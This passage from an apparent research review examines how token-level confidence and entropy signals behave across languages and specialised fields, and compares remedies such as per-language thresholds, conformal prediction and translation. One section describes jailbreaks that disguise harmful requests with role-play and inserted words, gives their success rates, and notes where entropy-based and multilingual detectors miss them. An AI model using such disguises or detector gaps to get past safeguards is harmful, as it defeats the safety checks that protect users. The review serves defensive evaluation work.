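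### Detecting attacks from the entropy of the answer

Some evidence comes from SENTRY, a detector that Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. They expected a safety-trained model to be confident both when it answers a harmless question and when it refuses a harmful one, but less confident when an attacker has disguised a harmful request to get it past the model's training. SENTRY has the model write ten tokens and computes

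$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$. The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence more. SENTRY raises an alarm if the score exceeds the level that three quarters of harmless prompts stay below, unless the answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores for 50 prompts of each kind. The disguised prompts combined a harmful request with devices such as role-play instructions and inserted words.

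| Model | Harmless: score | Plain harmful: score | Plain harmful: answered | Disguised harmful: score | Disguised harmful: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0% | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 62% | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (8B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 94% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86% | 0.16 | 96% |

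On Llama 3, SENTRY caught every successful attack and raised about 19 false alarms on the 100 other prompts. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, its F1 score was 77% to 82% on four Llama models. Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, reached 54% at most, but it had only ten tokens to judge. SENTRY didn't work on Vicuna, which answered disguised attacks more confidently than harmless questions.

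For low-resource languages, the scores for plain harmful requests matter most, because a plain request that the model fails to refuse is the usual problem there. DeepSeek's model answered 94% of these requests with a typical score of 0.16, close to the 0.12 for harmless ones. Judging by the published quartiles, SENTRY's threshold would flag about half of those answers, and only slightly more than a quarter of Mistral's. By design, it also flags a quarter of harmless prompts. (The researchers decided by keyword whether a model had answered, which they say works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna.)

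SENTRY may also be detecting the disguise more than the harm. All 50 disguised prompts for a given model used the same wrapping, and the study had no harmless requests in that wrapping for comparison. For DeepSeek's model, the lower and upper quartiles of the scores on disguised prompts were both 0.81, which suggests that the model began most of these answers with the same words, whatever the request.

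Rubenbauer and colleagues tested only English prompts. They argue that SENTRY is less tied to particular languages than Llama Guard, but warn that its measure of meaning, which uses English word vectors, may work less well in low-resource languages. The refusal phrases are also in English. The ten-token limit is another obstacle because Llama 3's tokenizer splits Khmer so finely that ten tokens hold about as much content as one English token, which is too little to show whether the model is refusing.

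False alarms could be an even bigger problem. When Datta and colleagues asked harmless questions about capitals, entropy was about four times as high in Bengali as in English. SENTRY's score isn't entropy, but if it rises similarly in Bengali, a threshold set in English would flag many ordinary questions from Bengali speakers.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) looks instead for a trend in entropy at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. This trend distinguished attacks from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of about 80%. Entropy fell during attacks in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma, so a developer has to know which direction to look for in each model. The attacks came from three English collections, and it is unknown whether the direction stays the same in other languages.

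### Confident mistakes about harmful content

A developer can also have a separate model judge whether a text is harmful and pass low-confidence cases to a person. The decision models that Du and colleagues tested can do this, but outside English they were often wrong without having low confidence. On content-safety tasks, their accuracy averaged 4.3 points lower than in English, while their confidence averaged only 1.3 points lower.

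Swahili was by far the worst case. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points and overconfidence grew by 11.6, so confidence dropped by only three or four points. On toxicity items translated by people, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A confidence gate would flag few of these errors. The accuracy figures don't separate missed toxic texts from false alarms, and some of the loss may come from translation, which can make an insult milder or harsher.

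Tamil had the largest loss over all tasks, but its accuracy on safety tasks fell by only 5 points. This is probably because a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items, which tends to make tests easier. Even on these items, a Qwen3.8 model that the researchers fine-tuned was right only 53% of the time, and only 50% with English toxicity examples added to its training.

### A guardrail trained for many languages

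Developers can instead train a classifier to recognise harmful content in many languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built one on the older multilingual model XLM-R. They grouped 100 languages by how similarly XLM-R represents them, then trained the classifier on 13 high-resource languages chosen from all the groups. The classifier has about half a billion parameters, so it can check every request with little compute.

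Averaged over six safety tests, the larger version of CREST had an F1 score of 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 low-resource languages that weren't in its safety training. It scored 83.9% in Hausa and 84.1% in Sinhala. Bansal and Mishra attribute its lowest score, in Icelandic, to complex word forms that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. But it scored 85.0% in Georgian, which also has complex word forms and has its own script, so this splitting can't be the whole explanation.

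These averages overstate how well CREST tells harmful requests from similar harmless ones. One of the tests, JailbreakBench, contains equal numbers of both, so a classifier that flagged every request would get an F1 score of 67%. On this test, CREST scored 78% in English, 71% in Hausa and 69% in Thai.

The non-English training data and all the non-English versions of these six tests were machine-translated, which may also have inflated the scores. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test built from regional examples of harm, the larger version of CREST scored only 57%, while the smaller one scored 69%. Still, CREST has been tested in many low-resource languages, unlike SENTRY. Jiang and colleagues also tested their classifier in languages outside its training data, where it caught between 83% and 100% of attacks.

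### The missing tests

To test whether uncertainty helps where refusals fail, researchers would need to run an entropy-based detector on the same harmful and harmless prompts in many languages, using a threshold set on English prompts. They would also need to separate fluent harmful answers from muddled ones, and include harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the attacks. Without these controls, a detector could score well just by flagging muddled answers or odd formatting.

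*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* shows what such a test could report, though its detector compares meanings and doesn't use entropy. For each language, the paper gives the threshold, the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged. In one comparison, with false alarms held to about 1%, the detector caught 5% of attacks in English and between 5% and 9% in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Protection was almost equal across these languages only because the detector missed more than 90% of attacks in each.

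According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), evaluations of whether models could help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. For most languages, there may be no public refusal rates on requests for this kind of help to compare an uncertainty-based alarm against.

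## Do specialised subjects distort the signal as languages do?

A general tokenizer also splits some English words, such as drug names, into pieces. If splitting alone distorted confidence, a gate tuned on everyday English would go wrong on medical English much as it does on Tamil. Specialised subjects therefore test the tokenizer explanation without a change of language. The test is imperfect because missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can weaken the signal, just as unfamiliar vocabulary can. A model has usually read little about a rare drug, and some specialised questions require several steps of reasoning.

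### One drug name, several scores

*MedEIR* (2025), which describes a search model for medical text, compares a general tokenizer with one built for medicine. The general tokenizer splits "ibuprofen" into "ib", "up", "ro" and "fen", and "prednisone" into "pre", "d", "nis" and "one". The medical tokenizer keeps each name whole.

Once a model has written "ib" in an answer about painkillers, the rest of "ibuprofen" is almost certain to follow, so any uncertainty about which painkiller to name appears at the first piece. With prednisone, uncertainty can also appear at the last piece, because the related steroid prednisolone begins with the same eight letters. The table uses real splits but invented probabilities.

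| | ibuprofen | prednisone |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four pieces | 0.30, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Lowest probability | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| First piece | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Highest probability | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both names pass when scored by either mean and fail when scored by their lowest probability. Using only the first piece's probability flags ibuprofen but misses the uncertainty about prednisone.

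*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which its tokenizer splits into "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model gave "Ant" a low probability but the later tokens high ones, so the mean token probability was 0.754. If the last four tokens averaged 0.9, the first had a probability of about 0.17.

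Taking the maximum selects the most certain token if the measure is probability, but the least certain if it is entropy. One method that Ren and colleagues tested uses the highest token probability in the answer, which is nearly always close to 1 for a split term. With Llama 3.1 on simulated patients, this method ranked diagnoses much worse than the mean did. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) instead uses the highest entropy among a word's pieces, and applies it to technical identifiers such as "ge-0/0/10", the name of a network port.

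Scoring a whole answer by its most uncertain token brings back a bias against long text. Suppose each token of a correct answer independently has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. A 10-token answer causes a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a 100-token answer about 63% of the time. Text that the tokenizer splits into more tokens would therefore cause more false alarms.

### How finely tokenizers split specialised text

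Code used to fit general vocabularies badly, but that has largely changed. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found that the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss fit nearly the same amount of code into a token, while GPT-2's fits 29% to 51% less. The three newer tokenizers still differ widely on human languages.

In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026), the newer OpenAI tokenizers also did better than GPT-2's on code. All the OpenAI tokenizers performed about equally on news and grade-school maths problems. Poor vocabulary coverage is therefore unlikely to explain weak confidence scores on grade-school maths.

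Erdogan and colleagues also trained their own tokenizers and measured how predictable each token was from the tokens before it. When they trained and tested a BPE tokenizer on English, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous three or four fell from about 1 bit to almost zero as the training text grew. When they tested English tokenizers on Turkish, Chinese or code, the uncertainty stayed well above zero, and more English training text didn't consistently shorten the token sequences.

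Some of this difference comes from the method. Four long tokens cover more text than four short ones and rarely recur in the same order, which pushes an uncertainty estimate based on counts towards zero. The experiment also used no language model, so it can't show whether a model's confidence becomes unreliable. The confidence may stay reliable. Meister found that in languages outside the training mix, where the tokenizer fell back to short fragments, the model's predictions had high entropy but were calibrated. In that case, a safeguard would tend to hold back too many answers rather than trust too many wrong ones.

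### Entropy from biology to law

The best-known comparison of subjects is *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025). It tested four models on about 12,000 exam questions in English, most with ten options, across 14 subjects. The models answered each question with a number, which was one or two tokens long, and the researchers used the entropy of those tokens to predict errors. The table shows the AUROC for some subjects and for questions grouped by whether they needed complex reasoning.

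| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen (1.5B) | Qwen (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73% | 65% | 79% | 83% |
| Health | 60% | 55% | 67% | 77% |
| Physics | 63% | 44% | 64% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 54% | 63% | 73% |
| Law | 50% | 57% | 58% | 69% |
| No complex reasoning | 59% | 59% | 72% | 79% |
| Complex reasoning | 56% | 52% | 68% | 76% |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as biology, but hardly at all in mathematics. Phi-4 scored 73% in biology and 55% in mathematics, but the larger Qwen model reached 73% in mathematics.

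Reasoning also explains less than the conclusion suggests. Grouping the questions by whether they needed complex reasoning changed the AUROC by only three to seven points, while Phi-4's scores differed by 23 points between biology and law. The grouping may be unreliable, because it came from a language model whose difficulty ratings predicted errors no better than chance.

Other results suggest that it matters where in the answer uncertainty is measured. On maths problems, token probabilities ranked Ou and colleagues' bare final answers no better than guessing, but total log-probability ranked Zhang and colleagues' written-out solutions fairly well. Uncertainty may show at a wrong step even if the model then gives the final answer a high probability.

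The signal can vary as much within one subject. Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods on diagnoses that models wrote out in words. With Llama 3.1, entropy had an AUROC of 76.6% on cases from medical licensing exams and 50.1% on simulated patients. Both sets use medical vocabulary, so vocabulary alone can't explain the gap. But each set has fewer than 200 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

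Single-letter answers gave a steadier signal in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025). On 2,522 US licensing questions, the probability of the answer letter had an AUROC between 71% and 87% in nine models, with no significant difference between basic science and clinical questions. Perplexity did worse. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, its AUROC was 77%, compared with 84% for the letter probability, probably because perplexity covered the whole reply, including the model's required rating of its own confidence from 0 to 100.

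The legal evidence is much thinner, consisting only of the 1,101 law questions in the test by Sychev and colleagues. These are all multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well the signal works when a model writes out legal advice. Fragmentation is also a less obvious explanation for any distortion in law, because many legal terms are ordinary words with a special meaning. "Consideration", for example, is what each side gives in a contract. A general tokenizer probably keeps such a common word whole, but a model could still misunderstand its legal meaning.

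### Unfamiliar names and missing knowledge

Drug names can help separate vocabulary from knowledge because their endings often indicate the type of drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented names such as "dimicillin", which ends like a penicillin's name but belongs to no real drug. Models often described these drugs as if they were real. In the three models the researchers checked for hedging, most of these answers expressed no doubt.

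The researchers then examined whether models know real drugs or just recognise their endings. They measured the probability of the correct description for the real name ($p_{\text{real}}$), for an invented name with the real ending ($p_{\text{ending}}$) and for a wholly invented name ($p_{\text{invented}}$). For each drug, they averaged this score over ten sets of invented names:

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{invented}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{invented}}} .$$

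If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score would be 0.75, so the ending alone would account for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5 relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For 250 others, it didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

Tokenization didn't predict this reliance. Mo and colleagues compared the affix score with the number of tokens in each name and with how well the token boundaries matched the boundary before the name's ending. They found no significant correlation in three models, although two of these, Qwen2.5 and its medical version Meditron, presumably share a tokenizer.

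How often a name appeared in the training text did matter. On the multiple-choice questions, the more common a name was, the less the third model, OLMo, relied on its ending (a rank correlation of −0.21) and the more it relied on the whole name (0.17). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the problem is missing knowledge more than the way names are split into tokens.

Medical tuning made the model more likely to accept a plausible invented name. In open-ended questions, Meditron treated 71% of the invented names with real drug-name endings as real drugs, compared with 36% for Qwen2.5. This would be hard to detect with a confidence gate.

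### Errors in clinical documents

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) shows how much a threshold can depend on the task. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract medical terms from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports, and scored each term by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

On the labels, 97.7% of the terms were correct and the model was mostly underconfident, with an ECE of 1.8%. On the X-ray reports, about 80% were correct and the model was overconfident, with an ECE of 14.7%. A gate that allowed an error rate of 5% could accept every term from the labels but none from the reports.

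If the splitting of drug names inflated the scores, the labels should have shown the most overconfidence, but they didn't. This result isn't decisive, because the model was copying names from the label, which makes every piece of a name easy to predict. The grading also differed, since a language model judged the terms from the labels, while those from the reports had to match doctors' annotations exactly.

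Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the structure of the documents, and some of the errors support this explanation. In the X-ray reports, the model could misread ordinary English words, labelling a finding as definitely present when the report said that it "cannot be excluded". Even within the drug labels, the model was overconfident in the section on use in children, where only 74% of the terms were correct.

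Token entropy can also fail because it measures how predictable a statement is, not whether the evidence supports it. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, looked for statements in hospital discharge summaries that the patient's record didn't support. Plain token entropy detected these with an AUROC between 43% and 54% in two medical models. For example, an instruction to keep taking a common medicine is easy to predict, even if the record never mentions that medicine.

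Xiao and colleagues reached 88% to 94% in the same models with a trained classifier. It relied most on how the model's output changed when they removed the record, and also used the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. They say these neighbours help because medical concepts span several tokens. But unsupported statements also span several words, so neighbours could help even if every word were a single token.

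Missing information can cause similar failures even when the vocabulary doesn't change. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) altered 500 medical exam questions by adding uncertain wording or by making the correct answer unavailable. Accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, without a matching change in confidence, and some models kept giving confident answers when no correct option was left.

### Medicine in more than one language

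The signal weakened in small models when Bentegeac and colleagues moved from the US exam to one from mainland China. AUROC fell from 73% to 59% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and from 71% to 56% for Phi-3-Mini. Both models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, although the researchers call the performance "slightly lower".

They suggest that these models saw too little Chinese text in training. That is plausible for Llama, because its tokenizer uses only 1.3 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English and the answers were single letters. But the exams contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

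Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found a similar gap. For Qwen2.5, AUROC was 73.4% on English medical questions and 64.6% on Arabic ones, and ECE rose from 38.6% to 48.6%. Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, had an AUROC of only 60.0% in English and 57.9% in Arabic. Mariya doesn't attribute these differences to language, because the English questions were often about dentistry and the Arabic ones about anatomy or basic science.

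The study also shows that using answer letters doesn't always avoid problems with tokens. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. Counting only the Latin letters changed Jais's chosen option on 35% of the questions, although AUROC stayed almost the same.

None of these studies compares token-level uncertainty on the same specialised questions in several languages. Mariya reports that Abouzahir and colleagues tested models on an Arabic medical exam and its machine translation into English, but used the models' stated confidence, not token probabilities.

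A better experiment would use everyday, medical, legal and mathematical questions that people had translated into each language. Models would write out their answers, so that technical terms were split as they are in practice. Researchers would train two versions of each model on the same text, but only one would have whole technical terms in its vocabulary. They would also repeat each question with the necessary facts supplied, to help separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in reasoning.

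Suppose $F(s, L)$ is the share of right answers in subject $s$ and language $L$ that a gate rejects at a threshold set on everyday English. The extra penalty for medical Tamil is

$$E = \bigl[F(\text{medical, Tamil}) - F(\text{everyday, Tamil})\bigr] - \bigl[F(\text{medical, English}) - F(\text{everyday, English})\bigr].$$

Suppose the gate rejected 10% of right answers in everyday English, 15% in medical English and 25% in everyday Tamil. Adding the two increases to the 10% baseline would predict 30% in medical Tamil. A measured rate of 45% would mean that combining the subject and the language added another 15 points. If that excess shrank in the version that keeps technical terms whole, splitting them would be part of the cause.

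## Can the language gap be closed, and at what cost?

A developer can bring a gate's error rate in Tamil back to its target by giving Tamil its own threshold, without knowing what raised the rate. But if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil than in English, the gate will have to hold back more right answers to reach that target. Other remedies change the input text, the confidence score or the model itself. They can repair more but usually require more resources, and researchers have tested several of them only for accuracy.

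### A separate threshold for each language

Du and colleagues used labelled items to choose a threshold for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and tested it on other items. The English threshold had given about 92.5% accuracy in other languages. Thresholds based on 50 labelled items per language raised this to 93.7%, 200 items to 94.7% and 500 items to 94.9%, so most of the improvement came from the first 200 labels per language.

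The larger drawback is lower coverage. A gate that meets the 95% target accepts 85% of requests in English, 73% in the average other language and 60% in Tamil. Out of 1,000 Tamil requests, the English threshold accepted 800, of which 80 were wrong. Tamil's own threshold accepts 600, of which 30 are wrong. It blocks 50 more wrong answers but also 150 more right ones, which may be acceptable for medical advice but not for playing music.

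Yao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on voice commands. They fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error rate on half of their 1,000 commands and applied it to the other half. English coverage was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average of the other 50 languages. The average error rate on the new commands was 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the thresholds produced error rates above 5%. The procedure picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the sample, which leaves no margin for differences between the sample and new commands.

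### Thresholds with a guarantee

Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure that Yao and colleagues also tried, adds such a margin. It certifies a threshold only if the labelled sample would be unlikely when the true error rate is above 5%. Suppose the gate accepts 45 answers at a threshold of 0.99 and all are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of no errors would be $0.95^{45}$, or just under 10%, so the threshold passes a test at the 10% level. The procedure then tests 0.98, 0.97 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The chance that it certifies a threshold with a true error rate above 5% is at most 10%, provided future requests resemble the sample.

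With 83 labelled commands per language, the procedure certified no threshold for gpt-6-luna, because at 0.99 the gate never accepted more than 26 commands in any language. A gate without a certified threshold sends every request to a person. The table shows how often the procedure succeeded across many larger random samples in each of the 51 languages.

| Labelled commands per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
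|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Labelling 500 commands in each of 51 languages comes to 25,500 commands for a single task. Even then, Perplexity Decider's gate would accept 78% of commands in English and 46% in the average other language, counting failed certifications as zero coverage. The service would therefore be less available outside English on average, even though the guarantee limits errors.

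### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling leaves the threshold alone and adjusts the probabilities. A model computes a raw score $z_o$ for each option $o$ before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number $T$:

$$p_T(o) = \frac{e^{z_o/T}}{\sum_{o'} e^{z_{o'}/T}} .$$

If three options have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top option's probability is 0.67 with $T = 1$ and 0.51 with $T = 2$. A developer uses labelled answers to find the $T$ that makes confidence best match accuracy.

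Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so it can't change accuracy. It also hardly changes how answers rank by confidence. With two options, a higher temperature pulls every confidence towards 50% but keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, some answers can swap places, but the temperature adds no information about which of them are right.

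Du and colleagues fitted a temperature for each language on 500 items, which cut the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Applying the English temperature to other languages overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. For the two Qwen3.5 models, no single temperature helped. One temperature per language also can't correct differences between tasks. A temperature suited to safety tasks in Swahili, where the models were very overconfident, would make them underconfident on reasoning tasks.

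Improving the ranking requires a better signal. Zhou and colleagues tested layer averages, which gave a better signal for Llama 3 but not for Aya. Computing these averages requires access to hidden states.

### Returning several options

Conformal prediction gives up on a single answer when the model is unsure and returns a set of options. In its simplest form, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to the right option in each labelled example, and finds the cutoff $q$ that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new request $x$, the set is

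$$C(x) = \{\,o : p(o \mid x) \ge q\,\}.$$

If the cutoff is 0.2 and the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the set contains the top two. The set should contain the right option about 90% of the time. A gate can allow automatic action when the set has one option and send the decision to a person otherwise.

A cutoff shared by all languages can meet the 90% target on average but miss it badly in one of them. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vangala and Navya in which the sets contained the right label for only 77.5% of Somali texts. Using a separate cutoff for each language, based on 100 to 200 labels, fixed the shortfall.

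When Yao and colleagues applied the method to gpt-6-luna's answers to voice commands, separate cutoffs also reached the 90% target in every language on average. But they made automatic handling less equal, as English's lead over the lowest language in the share of single-option sets grew from 30 to 51 percentage points. If a model often gives the right option a low probability in a language, it needs a low cutoff there to include that option, and a low cutoff lets in other options too. Part of the increase came from gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimals. The 90% target applies to all sets together, so it doesn't limit errors among the single-option sets that the gate acts on.

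### Translating requests into English

Translation addresses the problem earlier, before the model reads the request. Yao and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, to translate all 50,000 non-English commands into English, then sent the translations to the three decision models. The table shows how far English remained ahead of the average other language. The upper rows count only commands that the model answered correctly in both languages.

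| English's lead, in points | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9, original text | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Threshold of 0.9, translated | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Own thresholds at 5% error, original text | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Own thresholds at 5% error, translated | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

Translation nearly closes the gap at the fixed threshold. It raised gpt-6-luna's coverage in Swahili from 36% to 58%, one point below English. But with thresholds that allow every language the same error rate, English keeps a clear lead, and the improvement on gpt-6-luna is too small to distinguish from chance.

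Some of the extra coverage therefore comes with extra errors. On Perplexity Decider, the share of accepted Swahili answers that were wrong rose from 4.0% to 6.1%. Mistranslation is a likely cause. If the translator turns "cancel the alarm" into "set the alarm", the decision model receives a clear English sentence and can assign a very high probability to the wrong option. That probability doesn't account for the translator's uncertainty.

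The commands in this test had been translated from English, so the translator might simply have restored the original wording. It did so exactly in 18% of cases, but the gap also shrank on the rest. Requests people wrote in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu provide better evidence. Translating these into English raised Microsoft-Decision-1's coverage from 43% to 81% and its accuracy from 70% to 92%. The other two models also improved on both measures, but by less.

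Voice commands lose little in translation, but other requests can lose more. *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning questions written in several languages, found that translating the questions into English helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on average to questions that depend on local culture, probably because the models lacked the cultural knowledge in any language. A translator can also soften an insult or refuse to translate a dangerous request.

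A prompt filter that measures perplexity after translation scores the translator's wording, not the user's. A harmless Tamil prompt would no longer look improbable, but an attack string might also look ordinary if the translator turned it into fluent English. An operator would need to test the filter again on translated attacks.

### Reasoning in English about the original question

A model can also read the question in the user's language and reason in English. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine uncertainty methods in 22 languages on multiple-choice questions, which models answered after writing out their reasoning. When the questions stayed in low-resource languages but the models reasoned in English, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially, and the gap with high-resource languages closed.

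Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but become unreliable when they generate text in those languages. This fits the view that a model's knowledge of a language matters most, because models are trained on far more English text. It also fits the tokenizer explanation, because a model that reasons in English generates English tokens. But the question is still just as fragmented, so fragmented input can't be the main obstacle in these tests.

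Scores based on token probabilities worked best in smaller models, but asking the model how confident it was worked best in larger ones. Developers who move to a larger model may therefore get better results by replacing the token-based score than by repairing it.

Multiple-choice questions suit this approach because nobody has to translate the answer back. In a chatbot, the model would have to write its answer in the user's language, and an uncertainty score for the English reasoning wouldn't cover mistakes in that last step. According to the research reviewed in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), English reasoning helps most when developers use it selectively. The paper also describes prompts that include both the original text and an English version, which would let the model check one against the other.

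### Equal quotas for the larger model

A gate that passes uncertain questions to a larger model can reserve an equal share of that model's capacity for each language. Hossen and colleagues did this by passing on the least certain half of the questions in each language, instead of the least certain half overall. This requires no labelled answers, only a way to identify each question's language. The table shows averages over their nine combinations of model family and test.

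| Language | Sent on, shared threshold | Accuracy, shared threshold | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bengali | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Quotas removed the differences in access, which had reached 30 percentage points, and barely changed overall accuracy. In seven of the nine combinations, any difference in overall accuracy was too small to detect. But results improved for English and worsened slightly for the other languages, so the average gap between English and Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points.

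Choosing better which questions to send to the larger model would affect accuracy far more than quotas do. On reading questions, the Qwen3 system got 66.3% right with a shared threshold and 0.7 points less with quotas. If it had always sent the larger model the questions it could correct, the system would have got 79.4% right with the same amount of help. Sending half of the questions to the larger model saved at most a third of the time needed to run it on all of them, and in one case less than 1%, because the gate can pick out the longest questions.

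### Correcting a score for length

None of these remedies changes how a score depends on the number of tokens. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* does so with a simple regression. It fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty $u$ of an answer from its length in tokens, $n$, and keeps only the difference between the actual and the predicted value:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha n + \beta).$$

An answer then counts as uncertain only if it is more uncertain than usual for its length. Fitting the line requires a collection of answers, but nobody has to grade them.

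In some tasks, such as maths, length is a genuine warning sign. For these tasks, the method fits another line that predicts an answer's quality $q$ from its length, and subtracts that prediction as well:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha n + \beta) - (\delta n + \gamma).$$

This lowers the uncertainty of answers whose length usually goes with high quality. It requires graded answers.

The paper measures success with a ratio that is 0 when a score is no better than random at picking out poor answers and 1 when it is perfect. On translation, the correction improved this ratio by 0.09 to 0.18 for sequence probability and by 0.02 to 0.05 for perplexity, depending on how the researchers judged quality. On grade-school maths, it improved the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity but did not improve it for sequence probability. All the translations were into English, so these results don't show whether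 the method corrects for differences between languages.

A line fitted on English could be badly wrong for other languages. Suppose it predicts 0.2 nats of total surprisal per token. A 20-token English answer with a surprisal of 5 nats is 1 nat above the prediction, so it looks slightly uncertain. If the same answer takes 170 tokens in Khmer and has a surprisal of 10 nats, it is 24 nats below the prediction. The Khmer answer would look extremely certain, even though the model assigned it a lower probability than the English one.

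Fitting a separate line for each language avoids this but introduces another problem. The corrected scores from a fitted line always average zero on the answers used to fit it. If a model is right 80% of the time in English and 30% in Khmer, its average corrected uncertainty would be zero in both languages. A shared threshold would then tend to accept similar shares of answers from each language, and many more of the Khmer ones would be wrong. The version with the quality line would restore the difference, but only if the developer had graded answers in Khmer. The developer could also use those answers to set a Khmer threshold directly.

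### Converting token probabilities into byte probabilities

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, remove a different distortion. Suppose a model gives the next token "pa" a probability of 0.10, "pan" 0.20 and "paper" 0.05, and no other valid split starts with these two letters. The probability that the text continues with the letters "pa" is then 0.35, not 0.10. For any text $x$, the method adds up the probabilities of all its cover encodings, which are the token sequences that the tokenizer could produce for a text starting with $x$, cut off at the token that contains the last byte of $x$:

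$$P(x) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{cover}(x)} P(t).$$

The probability of the next byte is the probability of the text with that byte added, divided by the probability of the text without it. The model needs no further training, but searching for cover encodings takes some extra computation.

The conversion matters most when a prompt stops in the middle of a token, as often happens when a model fills in missing code. Phan and colleagues improved results on such tasks by 18%. The conversion also lets developers average the predictions of models with different tokenizers, which raised scores by up to 3.7% over single models. A developer could combine a general model with one trained on Tamil this way, but the reported gains are in coding, reasoning and knowledge, not calibration.

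The conversion changes a confidence gate less than its name suggests. A finished answer can be split into tokens in only one valid way, so the conversion leaves its total probability the same. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens brings back the bias between scripts. The conversion also preserves whatever the model learned in training, including the preference Lesci and colleagues measured for strings that have their own token.

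### Training on varied splits

Reducing a model's dependence on its tokenizer takes further training. One approach is to train it on the same text split in many different ways. This is an old technique in machine translation. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which it raised the scores of mBERT and XLM-R by up to 2.5 points on a set of multilingual tests.

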